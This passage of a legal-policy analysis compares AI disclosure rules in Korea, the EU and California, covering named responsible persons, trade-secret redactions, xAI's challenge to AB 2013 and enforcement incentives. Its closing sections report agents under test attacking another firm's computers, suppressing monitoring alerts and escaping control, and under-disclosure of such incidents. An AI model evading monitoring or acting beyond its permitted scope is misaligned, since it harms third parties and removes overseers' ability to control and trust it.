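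OpenAI's sentence about repositories and community sites falls short of the EU's requirement but might well satisfy California's looser one. Researchers would also have few criteria for grading Korean notices, because the decree prescribes no form for them.

### Who has used the summaries

Researchers and journalists account for most of the documented use of the summaries so far, and they have used them mainly to show what is missing. The graders point out, for example, that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying users' comments to train Claude, and that Anthropic's summary contains nothing about the domains it copied from. The Commission has made the most consequential use, by treating the lack of a summary as a reason to send a company a formal request, which it can do without reading anything about training data.

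The Law Society of Ireland explains that the AI Office will check whether a company has filled in the training-data summary template correctly, but not whether the company trained on a particular work. A publisher that wants compensation must still prove the use in court.

Like Company's lawsuit against Google in Hungary illustrates the problem. The press publisher is suing over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) calls it the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's highest court. In November, Advocate General Szpunar, whose advice is not binding, recommended in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that the court decline to answer the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on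 the publisher's articles.

A list of crawled domains could have given that assumption some support if Google had published one for the relevant model and the publisher's site had been large enough to appear on it. Without the domain names, a publisher in this position needs other evidence.

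## Named responsible persons

A company can write a risk policy or a data summary without making any particular person responsible, but the Korean notice must also include the name and contact details of "the person who supervises and manages the relevant high-impact AI" (Article 27 of the decree, as Chambers (2025) translated the draft).

The Act requires human management and supervision of the system (Article 34(1)), but it does not require providers to name the person responsible. The decree requires providers to identify that person publicly. According to Baker Botts, the purpose is a clear line of accountability.

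The decree leaves several practical matters open. The Korean word for "person" can be singular or plural, and Shin & Kim translate it as "persons", so a company can presumably name one or several. The name is given for a particular system, but a company can apparently give the same name for many systems. The decree also doesn't specify the contact details. The sample form in the ministry's guideline on providers' duties lists a general company telephone number and email address as the contact for a product, so a shared line may well be enough. The decree doesn't require the named person to sign the notice or agree with its contents.

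### Who the person is not

The person named in the notice is supposed to oversee the system, and so should be able to find out whether the fault that affected the refused loan applicant also affected others. If the published number leads to a call centre, the applicant may reach only help-desk staff, who can log the complaint and perhaps pass it on.

Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a domestic agent. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the agent can be a corporation or a law firm. Shin & Kim list three tasks for the agent: submitting safety results for the largest models, asking the ministry to rule on high-impact status, and supporting the provider's high-impact duties. A law firm in Seoul could do all this for an American provider without supervising any AI, but the provider would still have to name someone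 who does. As far as the decree's wording goes, that person doesn't have to live in Korea or speak Korean.

The EU AI Act's version of the agent is the authorised representative. A provider outside the EU gives this representative a written mandate to keep documents and deal with the authorities. The representative must end the mandate if the provider breaks its obligations, but has no control over the system.

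A loan officer who reviews single decisions has some control, but only over one application at a time. In an example from the guideline's template for a company's safety file, the system sends loan refusals to a queue, where a human expert makes the final decision. That expert could approve a loan without changing the scoring model. Whoever manages the system should be asking why so many refusals in the queue turn out to be wrong.

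Directors may be liable to their company, and sometimes to outsiders, for serious failures in their duties. This liability comes from company law and does not depend on the AI notice, so naming an engineer on the website doesn't transfer it to the engineer.

### Rank, powers and liability

Neither the decree nor the guideline sets a rank for the named person. Under the guideline, companies need not hire an AI safety specialist and can assign the oversight work to existing staff alongside their other duties. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) describes the same flexibility for risk-management staff, depending on the company's size and capacity.

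The guideline's answer on staffing emphasizes clearly defined authority to intervene at once when something goes wrong. But the company is responsible for the oversight tasks in the ministry's technical notice, such as inspections and training, and can divide them among several employees.

The guideline's checklist doesn't connect those tasks to the published name. It has eight questions on human oversight, including whether the business can pause or restart the system and whether someone is in charge of regular inspections. None is about whether the person named in the notice can do any of this. The template for the safety file has a table of the people who manage risk and their powers, but its chapter on human oversight has no space for a name.

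Under the guideline, risk staff should be separate from planning and development, and as independent as possible. The guideline does not expressly apply this to the person named in the notice, so that person could be the developer whose work needs checking.

The Act's fines apply to the business, and neither the Act nor the decree creates a penalty for the named person. Anyone who neglects a dangerous system might lose their job or face an ordinary lawsuit, whether or not they are the named person.

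Baker Botts calls the person a "responsible manager", which suggests more seniority than the text requires. In the ministry's hiring example, an assistant manager writes the safety file, a more senior colleague reviews it and the chief executive approves it. A company could probably defend naming any of the three.

### Officers under other laws

Other laws show what a government can add to a name. The table compares the Korean AI duty with five of them.

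| Rule | Does the public see a name? | What the person must do | Protection or personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, AI Basic Act decree | Yes | Manage and supervise the system | None stated |
| EU, data protection officer | Not necessarily; contact details are compulsory | Advise the organisation and monitor its compliance | No instructions on how to do the job, and no dismissal for doing it |
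| Korea, privacy officer | The officer's name or a department's | Run the privacy programme and handle complaints | Company must let the officer work independently |
| EU, person responsible for regulatory compliance (medical devices) | Yes, in an EU database | See that the maker checks devices before release, keeps its documents current and reports incidents | No disadvantage for doing the job properly |
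| Britain, Senior Managers Regime | Yes, in a public register | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area of the firm | Fines and bans |
| United States, Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes, in the company's reports | As chief executive or finance chief, certify the accounts | Up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false report |

The two European officers have their own duties and some protection against an employer that dislikes their advice. A data protection officer reports to the highest level of management and, according to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, is not personally responsible for the organisation's breaches. Under the same guidance, the organisation and the officer decide whether to publish the officer's name, but the organisation must give it to the authority. The medical-device rule requires the officer to have either a relevant degree and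 a year's experience, or four years' experience without a degree.

Britain and the United States go further and penalise individuals. A British bank cannot appoint a senior manager without the regulator's approval, and it must state in writing what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager of the area concerned, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. The American law requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign a certification that they have reviewed each report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood.

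The Korean AI duty specifies the named person's job and little else, so in practice it provides a contact. Korean law can be stricter for other roles. It normally requires the privacy officer to be an executive, and it requires large internet companies to appoint an executive as information security chief. The guideline compares AI risk staff with both officers. It presents the privacy officer's guaranteed independence as a lesson for AI risk staff, and says they should understand ethics, law and social science as well as technology. The decree sets none of these requirements for the person named in the notice.

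Korean banks are under a regime much closer to the British one. Since January 2025 they have had to give the financial authorities a "responsibility map" that assigns areas of the business to individual executives. The authorities can sanction executives who neglect their areas. A bank that buys loan scores therefore probably has an executive who answers for lending. The company that produces the scores is not a bank, so its named person has no comparable position.

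### The argument for a name

The argument that naming someone will make a system safer has four premises:

1. Outsiders can reach the person.
2. The person knows the system well enough to tell a real fault from an ordinary disappointment.
3. The person has the power to change or stop the system.
4. Neglecting it would cost the person something.

If all four premises hold, a complaint about one refused loan can lead to a repair that helps thousands of borrowers. The fourth also gives the named person a reason to look for faults before anybody complains.

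The decree guarantees only the first premise, and even that depends on who answers the phone. Good companies will make the other premises true without being required to. The decree also seems to permit each of the following three arrangements.

Suppose a loan-scoring company names a junior employee as its responsible person: the assistant manager who wrote its safety file and knows the system in detail, perhaps better than any director. A self-employed applicant calls to say that the score seems to ignore seasonal income, and the assistant manager confirms that it does. The assistant manager can write a memo, but only the head of product, who is busy, can order a new version. If a newspaper later reports the fault, it will name the assistant manager, the one employee who tried to get it fixed.

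Naming someone more senior would not be enough, because a chief executive has the power to stop the system but may know nothing about seasonal income. The company needs a process for getting the assistant manager's finding to someone with authority, and the public notice need not describe that process.

Suppose the company names its head of model risk as the responsible person, who may suspend the system under the written policy. The spring test finds more errors among borrowers over 60 than the policy allows, and the head of model risk orders a suspension. The sales director points out that the company's largest customer will decide next week whether to renew its contract, and the chief executive lets the system run.

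The officer was reachable and informed and had formal authority, but the system kept producing bad scores. The notice still names the officer, which now misleads readers about who is in charge. The British regime would handle this better, because the regulator could ask what both the chief executive and the risk officer did. A Korean company could achieve something similar by recording in its safety file each overruled suspension and who overruled it, so that an inspector would later know whom to question.

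A large software company might sell forty high-impact systems to banks, hospitals and employers, and name the same person as responsible for all of them. If each system is tested quarterly, that person has 160 sets of results to consider every year. With about 220 working days, they would have less than a day and a half for each, even if they did no other work.

One person might be able to take responsibility for forty AI systems if they are all copies of one credit model, adjusted for forty banks. If the systems range from X-ray analysis to hiring, the named person can only know the teams that run them. A senior executive with a competent specialist for each system may still be the right person to name, because the executive can stop any of the systems. But a hospital with an urgent question about an X-ray needs the specialist's contact details.

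### Evidence from banks and company accounts

People named on a public page may take more care and ask for the powers they lack, even if the law gives them no new duty. Research on banking and accounting rules is relevant, although most of those rules do much more than name someone.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, reported in its 2020 *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* that about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own supervisor and the survey had no comparison group. In 2023 the authority used the regime to fine Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank properly supervised a supplier before a botched move to a new computer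 system. Unlike Abarca, who had a defined responsibility for that area, the person named in a Korean AI notice may have none.

Studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act have measured behaviour more directly. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined American companies' accounts from 1987 to 2005. After the Act passed in 2002, companies relied less on accounting estimates to improve their reported profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. Executives may have become more careful about the accounts they signed but found another way to reach their profit targets. The study cannot isolate the effect of certification, because the Act also tightened audits and internal controls, and the Enron scandal had recently alarmed executives.

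Investors' reactions to certification were mixed. In 2002, shortly before the Act, the American securities regulator ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that shares in the 42 bank holding companies among them rose on certification. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the wider group and found no meaningful reaction. One possible explanation is that a personal oath matters more when a business is hard for outsiders to understand. That could apply to AI systems, which are hard to understand, but the Korean notice contains no oath.

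The closest parallel to the Korean duty is a rule for auditors. Britain began to require the partner in charge of a company's audit to sign the report in their own name. Previously, only the firm had signed. Under the law, signing does not add to the partner's civil liability. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature*, compared audits before and after the change, with companies in other countries as a control. Audit quality improved on several measures. For example, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits, and auditors qualified their opinions more often. Audits also became more expensive.

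The United States chose a weaker rule. Since 2017 audit firms have had to name the partner in a form filed with the audit regulator, which puts the name in a public database, but the partner does not have to sign the audit report personally. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared affected audits with several control groups and found little evidence that audit quality had changed.

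The two results may differ because signing makes a partner stop and consider the report. They may also differ because of timing. The British rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, and American audits were already under closer supervision by 2017. Two countries are too few to separate the two explanations.

Naming someone in a Korean notice probably has less effect than these studies of audit partners suggest. An audit partner knows the company's accounts, can refuse to approve them and already has a professional licence to lose. The assistant manager at the loan-scoring company would get publicity without that power or personal risk. The Korean notice also resembles the American form more than the British signature, since the named person signs nothing.

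### Scapegoating, harassment and privacy

The scapegoating objection is that a published name gives an angry public and an embarrassed company someone convenient to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this problem in accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

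This objection is strong against a rule that names people without giving them power. Elish's description would fit both the assistant manager and the overruled risk officer. The objection is much weaker against a rule that names whoever can actually stop the system, because that person can avoid the blame by acting. The British test of reasonable steps also helps, because it gives a defence to a manager who did the job properly. The Korean rule provides neither safeguard, so a company that wanted a scapegoat could easily blame the person it had named.

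Publishing the names of responsible people exposes them to a real danger of harassment in Korea. In March 2024, an official in the city of Gimpo died days after users of an online forum posted the official's name and work number and blamed the official for traffic jams caused by road repairs. The Interior Ministry responded with measures to protect public employees, and many public bodies removed staff names from their websites. A person named as responsible for a loan-scoring system could also be harassed, because loan decisions disappoint far more people than a lane closure does, and some of those people have just lost a home or a business.

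A shared telephone line staffed by trained people would reduce the number of abusive calls that reach the named person, but anyone with the name can still search for that person's social-media accounts or home address. British audit law lets a company leave the auditor's name out of the published report if there is a serious risk of violence or intimidation, provided that it gives the name to the government. The Korean decree has an exception for trade secrets but none for threats against the named person.

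The loss of privacy is smaller in ordinary cases. A name and a work number are personal information, but customers and business contacts often have them already, and the decree doesn't ask for a photograph, a private address or a career history. A more troubling problem is that old copies of the notice may still name an employee who has moved to another company, so a search for their name could turn up a system they stopped supervising five years ago.

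Publishing a role title instead of a name would avoid most of these problems. The loan-scoring company could list "Head of model risk" with a monitored telephone number, and would not have to change the page whenever somebody left. Korean privacy law already accepts a department's name and contact details in place of the officer's name. A title is probably as good for a refused applicant, who wants an answer and does not much mind who gives it.

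If companies published only a job title, readers could not tell whether anybody holds the post or whether the same person supervises forty systems. People might also take less care if their own name were not public, though the American audit study suggests that this effect may be small. The ministry could make up for most of this by requiring companies to give it the name privately, as European data protection authorities do, and by checking from time to time that the person exists and has the stated powers. This would add a filing duty for companies that currently file very little.

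For now, a title alone does not comply, because the decree asks for a name. The company is free to add to it:

> Han Ji-woo, the head of model risk, reports to the chief executive and may suspend the scoring system without the sales department's agreement. Only the chief executive can lift a suspension, and must record the reasons.

From this invented four-line entry, a bank can learn who can stop the scores and who can overrule that decision. If the scores continue after a failed test, a journalist will know to ask for the chief executive's reasons.

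## What may be withheld, and who checks the rest

Disclosure laws let companies withhold some facts, and they depend on somebody to catch companies that publish false information or none at all. The journalist who asks for the chief executive's reasons faces the same two problems. The company may reply that the reasons are a trade secret, and if it does give them, the journalist has to decide whether to believe them.

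### How each law treats secrets

The Korean decree lets a provider leave trade secrets out of its notice. Korean law generally defines a trade secret as useful information that is not public, has economic value of its own, and is managed as a secret. The provider applies this definition itself, and the decree does not appear to require it to mark omissions. Suppose the loan-scoring company uses eleven facts about each applicant and considers three of them trade secrets. Its notice could list the other eight, and readers would probably think the list was complete. An inspector could find the missing three in the company's files.

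California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its framework or transparency report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a summary by the American law firm ZwillGen. The published version must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as possible without revealing the secret. The developer must also keep the full text for five years. Under the disclosure rule, the loan-scoring company would have to write something like "We have left out three of the eleven facts because competitors could copy them." A bank could then ask to see the three in confidence.

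No official approves these redactions in advance. ZwillGen warns companies against cutting so much that a document loses its purpose, but a company's own lawyers judge when that has happened.

Under the AI Act's preamble, the training-data summary should take account of trade secrets, and the EU template does this by limiting what providers must disclose. A provider never has to argue that a licence is secret, for example, because the template doesn't require the licensor's name. However, a provider has no obvious way to withhold information that the template does require, such as the list of crawled domains. This approach leaves less room for abuse than the Korean exception, but it also protects some information that was never secret, such as a licensing deal that both sides have announced.

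California's AB 2013, on training data, contains no exception for trade secrets, and this is one reason why xAI sued.

### When secrecy is justified

The argument for withholding a fact from the public has three premises:

1. The fact is secret.
2. It is valuable because it is secret.
3. Publishing it would help the company's rivals more than it would help the public.

Whether information qualifies as a trade secret depends mostly on whether it is secret and valuable. Weighing the benefit to rivals against the public's interest in disclosure is a political decision, and the Korean exception does not require it. A provider can therefore leave a secret and valuable fact out of the notice, however much applicants need it.

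A list of crawled sites is a moderately good candidate for secrecy. Website owners can see a named crawler in their server logs, so thousands of people each know one entry, but probably nobody outside the company knows the whole list. A rival could use it to send its own crawler to the same sites. The well-known sites, such as Wikipedia, are worth little to a rival because it already knows about them. The unusual ones are worth more, and so is the method of filtering the pages, which the list would not reveal.

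Each publisher needs only its own entry, so a company could offer a search tool that lets publishers check whether a domain is listed after proving they own it. This would avoid revealing the full list to rivals. It would be less useful to researchers, who want to examine the data as a whole.

A licensing deal contains several facts, and the argument for withholding applies to only some of them. The price is usually secret, and it is valuable because a rival could use it to decide what to bid and the next publisher could use it to decide what to ask. Readers rarely need it. The partner's name is often already public because both companies have announced the deal. If they have not, the name may reveal a coming product, for example when an AI company licenses a hospital's records, but that reason for withholding it ends once the product is on sale. A novelist whose publisher signed the deal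 has good reason to want the name.

**An error rate** is the hardest of the three to justify keeping secret. The loan-scoring company may well have told nobody about its 14% error rate for borrowers over 60, and it may lose sales if the figure gets out. LawAI, a research institute, explains that specific "nuts and bolts" information, such as a recipe, is easier to claim as a trade secret than general information, because competitors can replicate it. An error rate is specific, but it contains nothing a competitor could use to build a better system. Keeping it secret is valuable mainly because customers would act on it, which is a reason to publish it.

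Publishing some error rates would also create a security risk. A bank that published which kinds of fraud its system usually misses would help fraudsters. SB 53 sensibly treats security as a separate ground for redaction, so a company does not have to present a security risk as a trade secret.

### xAI's case against California

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a short data statement, which it said revealed no secrets. It then asked the court to suspend the law until the case was decided, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused on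 4 March 2026. PPC Land (2026), a digital-marketing news site, describes the ruling in detail.

The state first argued that xAI had no right to sue because nobody had taken action against it. The judge disagreed because xAI had published very little and plainly did not want to publish more, and the state had declined to rule out enforcement.

**The takings claim.** The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Whether a disclosure law takes that property depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it created or handed over the information. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that AB 2013 covers models older than the law,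 which helps xAI's claim.

The claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets. It argued that differences between companies' datasets matter commercially, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI even acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). American courts can let a company file such details under seal, so xAI may be able to fix this without publishing anything.

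xAI claimed that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. It wanted the court to apply "strict scrutiny", a test that few laws survive. California replied that the law regulates commercial speech, so the easier "intermediate" test applies. Under that test, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary.

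The judge largely accepted California's view. Courts in that part of the country would normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that makes a company address the public directly, but AB 2013 gives customers information about a product they might use. The judge found it hard to believe xAI's argument that no consumer could usefully judge a model from facts about its training data. xAI also suggested that the law was aimed at bias in AI, which would make the required speech politically controversial. The judge found that the language about bias came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and that the law contained nothing like it.

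xAI came closest to winning on this claim, because the court had too little evidence to decide whether the law goes further than necessary. The order concludes that xAI showed "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes it. Emergency relief requires a likelihood of success. The American law firm Jones Walker stresses that the judge did not declare the law constitutional.

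xAI also claimed that AB 2013 is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point". The judge noted that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

The case continues, and IAPP expected an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The outcome may depend largely on how much detail California requires. OpenAI and Anthropic posted very general statements under AB 2013 without suing. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts these statements, xAI will struggle to show that compliance destroys valuable secrets. California could therefore make the law easier to defend against the takings claim by requiring less detail, but readers would then learn less from the statements. Statements too vague to help anyone choose a product would also weaken the argument that disclosure informs customers.

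The result also matters for SB 53, whose right to redact gives it some protection against a takings claim but none against the compelled-speech claim. SB 53 might even be more exposed to the compelled-speech claim than AB 2013. The judge treated AB 2013's disclosures as commercial speech because they help people decide what to use, whereas a framework on catastrophic risk is arguably written for everyone who might be harmed, including people who will never be customers. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's broadest arguments would also threaten long-established disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment.

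### From a missing notice to a fine

No regulator approves a Korean notice before the company posts it. If the loan-scoring company posts nothing, it pays a fine only after all of the following have happened:

1. The ministry learns of the possible breach, or receives a complaint.
2. It investigates and finds a breach.
3. It orders the company to stop or correct the breach.
4. The company disobeys the order.

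Any fine is at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to DLA Piper. The ministry can decide whether to take each of its enforcement steps, and it is generally taking none during the guidance period.

The same maximum fine applies to a company that fails to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact AI, but the ministry can impose it without first giving an order. A company that leaves this one-sentence notice out of its contract with a bank can therefore be fined sooner than one that publishes none of its risk policy.

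A company might even dispute the order, because the minister can order companies to correct breaches of Article 34(1) of the Act, but the duty to publish is only in the decree. The ministry would presumably reply that the decree explains how to carry out the article. A challenge would be worthwhile only if withholding the information mattered more to the company than the legal fees.

False notices are harder to deal with, because DLA Piper's list of breaches that lead to orders or fines does not specifically include false statements in a notice. Suppose the loan-scoring company claims to test its system every quarter but has not done so for a year. The ministry could treat the missing tests as a failure to carry out the risk plan and order a correction. The company could then start testing, or try to change the plan and delete the promise, and neither would lead to a fine.

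Korea's general law on labelling and advertising may be more useful, since it forbids false claims and allows surcharges of up to 2% of related sales. It would apply only if the Fair Trade Commission, which enforces it, regarded the notice as advertising. That seems plausible if the company sends the notice to banks as part of a sales pitch, but less so if it only posts it on its website.

### Penalties in America and Europe

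SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. "Materially" excludes errors too small to matter. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The general ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

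Only the attorney general can seek those penalties. Steptoe, another American law firm, notes that members of the public cannot sue under the law, but employees can if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Once the employee has made an initial case, the company must prove that it did not retaliate. These employees may be the law's best protection against false statements, because they know whether the tests took place.

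| Law | What leads to a penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, public notice | Disobeying a corrective order | 30 million won |
| Korea, user notice | Failing to tell users | 30 million won |
| California, SB 53 | A missing or inadequate document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| California, AB 2013 | No penalty of its own; the state would probably use its Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation |
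| New York, RAISE Act | Breaking the law's disclosure or reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking the provider's duties, or misleading the regulator in reply to a formal request | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's proposed penalties were once much higher. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ZwillGen reported before the governor signed it.

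The Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 penalty applies to each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person misled. On that basis, 400 misled customers would cost a company $1 million, as much as one violation of SB 53, and a chatbot may have millions of users in the state. SB 53's limit could therefore be the lower of the two if a court treated one false framework as one violation, however many people read it.

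### What the penalties do to incentives

The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose it costs the loan-scoring company 5 million won in staff time to write and post its notice, and there is a 10% chance that the ministry will notice a missing one and issue an order. If the company posts the notice only when ordered to, it will pay an average of 500,000 won (10% of 5 million) instead of the full 5 million.

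The small maximum fine is a weakness, but the free first warning is a bigger one, because a company that obeys the order never pays the fine. Even if the National Assembly raised the maximum a thousandfold, to 30 billion won, waiting for an order would still be cheaper as long as the chance of receiving one was below 100%. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article about the draft decree, Min calls the fine a "nominal sum" and expects serious oversight to come from privacy law instead.

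The size of the fine matters only to a company that would defy the order. If there is an 80% chance that the ministry punishes defiance with the full 30 million won, a company that never intends to post a notice can expect to pay 10% × 80% × 30 million, or 2.4 million won. That is still less than the cost of the notice, though the ministry could presumably issue a second order and a second fine.

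Customers could change the result. Suppose a bank that pays the company 200 million won a year would leave if the ministry issued an order. Waiting would then cost 10% × (5 million + 200 million), or 20.5 million won, on average, and posting the notice at once would be cheaper. The threat of losing customers matters only if banks hear about the orders and care about them.

The American and European penalties apply without a first warning, so their size matters more. A hypothetical developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion could gain $50 million by publishing a false document, such as a misleading safety report in California that lets it release a model a month early, or a false training-data summary in the EU. In this example, the regulator has a 5% chance of proving the case and always obtains the maximum penalty when it does.

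| Penalty | Maximum | Average cost at a 5% chance | Chance needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $50,000 | Not possible |
| SB 53, 100 violations | $100 million | $5 million | 50% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $30 million | 8.3% |

Even the European fine would not quite deter this company. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the true averages are probably lower. But the table leaves out the consequences that executives may fear most, such as a court order to change how the company works, the departure of angry staff, or a lawsuit that makes internal emails public. Most companies also do not lie whenever it would be profitable, so the penalties matter most for a company that is already tempted to.

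### Enforcement so far

Korea's sanctions are largely untested because the guidance period has been in effect for as long as the law has. The EU's AI Office has asked developers for information but does not seem to have fined anyone over a training-data summary. California has gone furthest in enforcement, though so far it is unclear how much of that enforcement involves its disclosure laws.

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came from the Midas Project. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group accused OpenAI of breaking its own published framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk, for instance to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had put the model in that category, but the Midas Project said the company released it without those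 safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read it as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and did not think this model could. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. The attorney general's office would not comment.

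OpenAI may have meant this all along, but a promise does little to restrain a developer that can decide what the promise means when the time comes to keep it. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith gives companies another reason to prefer vague wording.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after AI agents the company was testing attacked another firm's computers. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds on its first page, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant rather than $1 million, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which suggests that it is not asking for SB 53's penalties.

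SB 53 may still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, and a breach of another statute can count as one.

The suit is at least partly about whether what OpenAI published was true. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, that these statements were misleading, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A court could find that a company deceived the public in this way even if no law required it to publish anything. A developer too small for SB 53's penalties could face the same kind of claim.

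OpenAI disputes the suit. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that it singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In August, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

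OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the others, even to the state. Steptoe explains that a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke out of a test and damaged a database might not qualify under either rule.

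The complaint also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. According to Boone, the complaint cites an October report disclosing that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI had kept both findings to itself, the state would have had less evidence to quote. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed this, and they may advise their clients to publish only what the law requires.

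## User-protection notices, and whether users benefit

A fine against the loan-scoring company would not help the applicant it scored badly. Two items in the Korean notice are more relevant to that applicant. The company must post its measures for protecting users and the main points of its plan for explaining results, including the criteria and methods of explanation.

### What the two items contain

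According to Eichen, the ministry's guideline expects a business that supplies an AI product to tell users what data it processes and let them stop using the product, object to decisions and ask for explanations. The business should also have procedures for redress and compensation. The guideline puts all of this under "user protection", but the same heading also covers work that users never see, such as data security, testing in the real setting and plans for handling incidents. A company could probably fill its entry with security measures and leave out complaints.

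The explanation plan sets out who receives explanations, when, for which functions, with what content and by what method. "Criteria" here could mean either the facts that determine a score, which an applicant would like to know, or the company's rules for deciding when to explain a score. A company using the second meaning could state that it answers written requests within a month, without mentioning income or debts.

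A bigger problem is that the bank, not the applicant, counts as the user. The company could therefore offer loan officers a helpline and compensate the bank for system failures without offering applicants anything.

The notice is also only one of three messages that might concern the loan.

| Message | Who receives it | When | What it might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Anyone who looks for it | At any time | Scores depend mainly on income, debts and occupation |
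| User notice | The bank | Before it uses the product | This product uses high-impact AI |
| Individual explanation | The refused applicant | After asking for it | Your second car loan lowered your score the most |

Shin & Kim report that a provider does not have to notify users if it uses the AI solely for its own internal business. A bank that built its own scoring system might claim this exception. Eichen reads the duty more broadly and says it appears to cover a business that uses a high-impact system to provide a service. On that reading, a bank might have to notify applicants, although the ministry's examples suggest otherwise.

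An applicant who wants an individual explanation gets more from other laws than from the AI Basic Act. Anguk Law Offices' *Korea's AI Framework Act* stresses that the Personal Information Protection Act still applies in full alongside the AI Basic Act. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse certain fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation, but a bank can reply that a loan officer made the decision. Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act fits the case better because it lets people ask whether an automated evaluation was made, what its result was and which main criteria and information it used. They can then submit favourable information, or ask for errors to be corrected and the score recalculated.

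These rights exist whether or not the loan-scoring company publishes anything. The public notice helps the applicant mainly if it makes these rights easier to use or adds to them.

### An entry for the loan scorer

A useful entry for the loan-scoring company might read:

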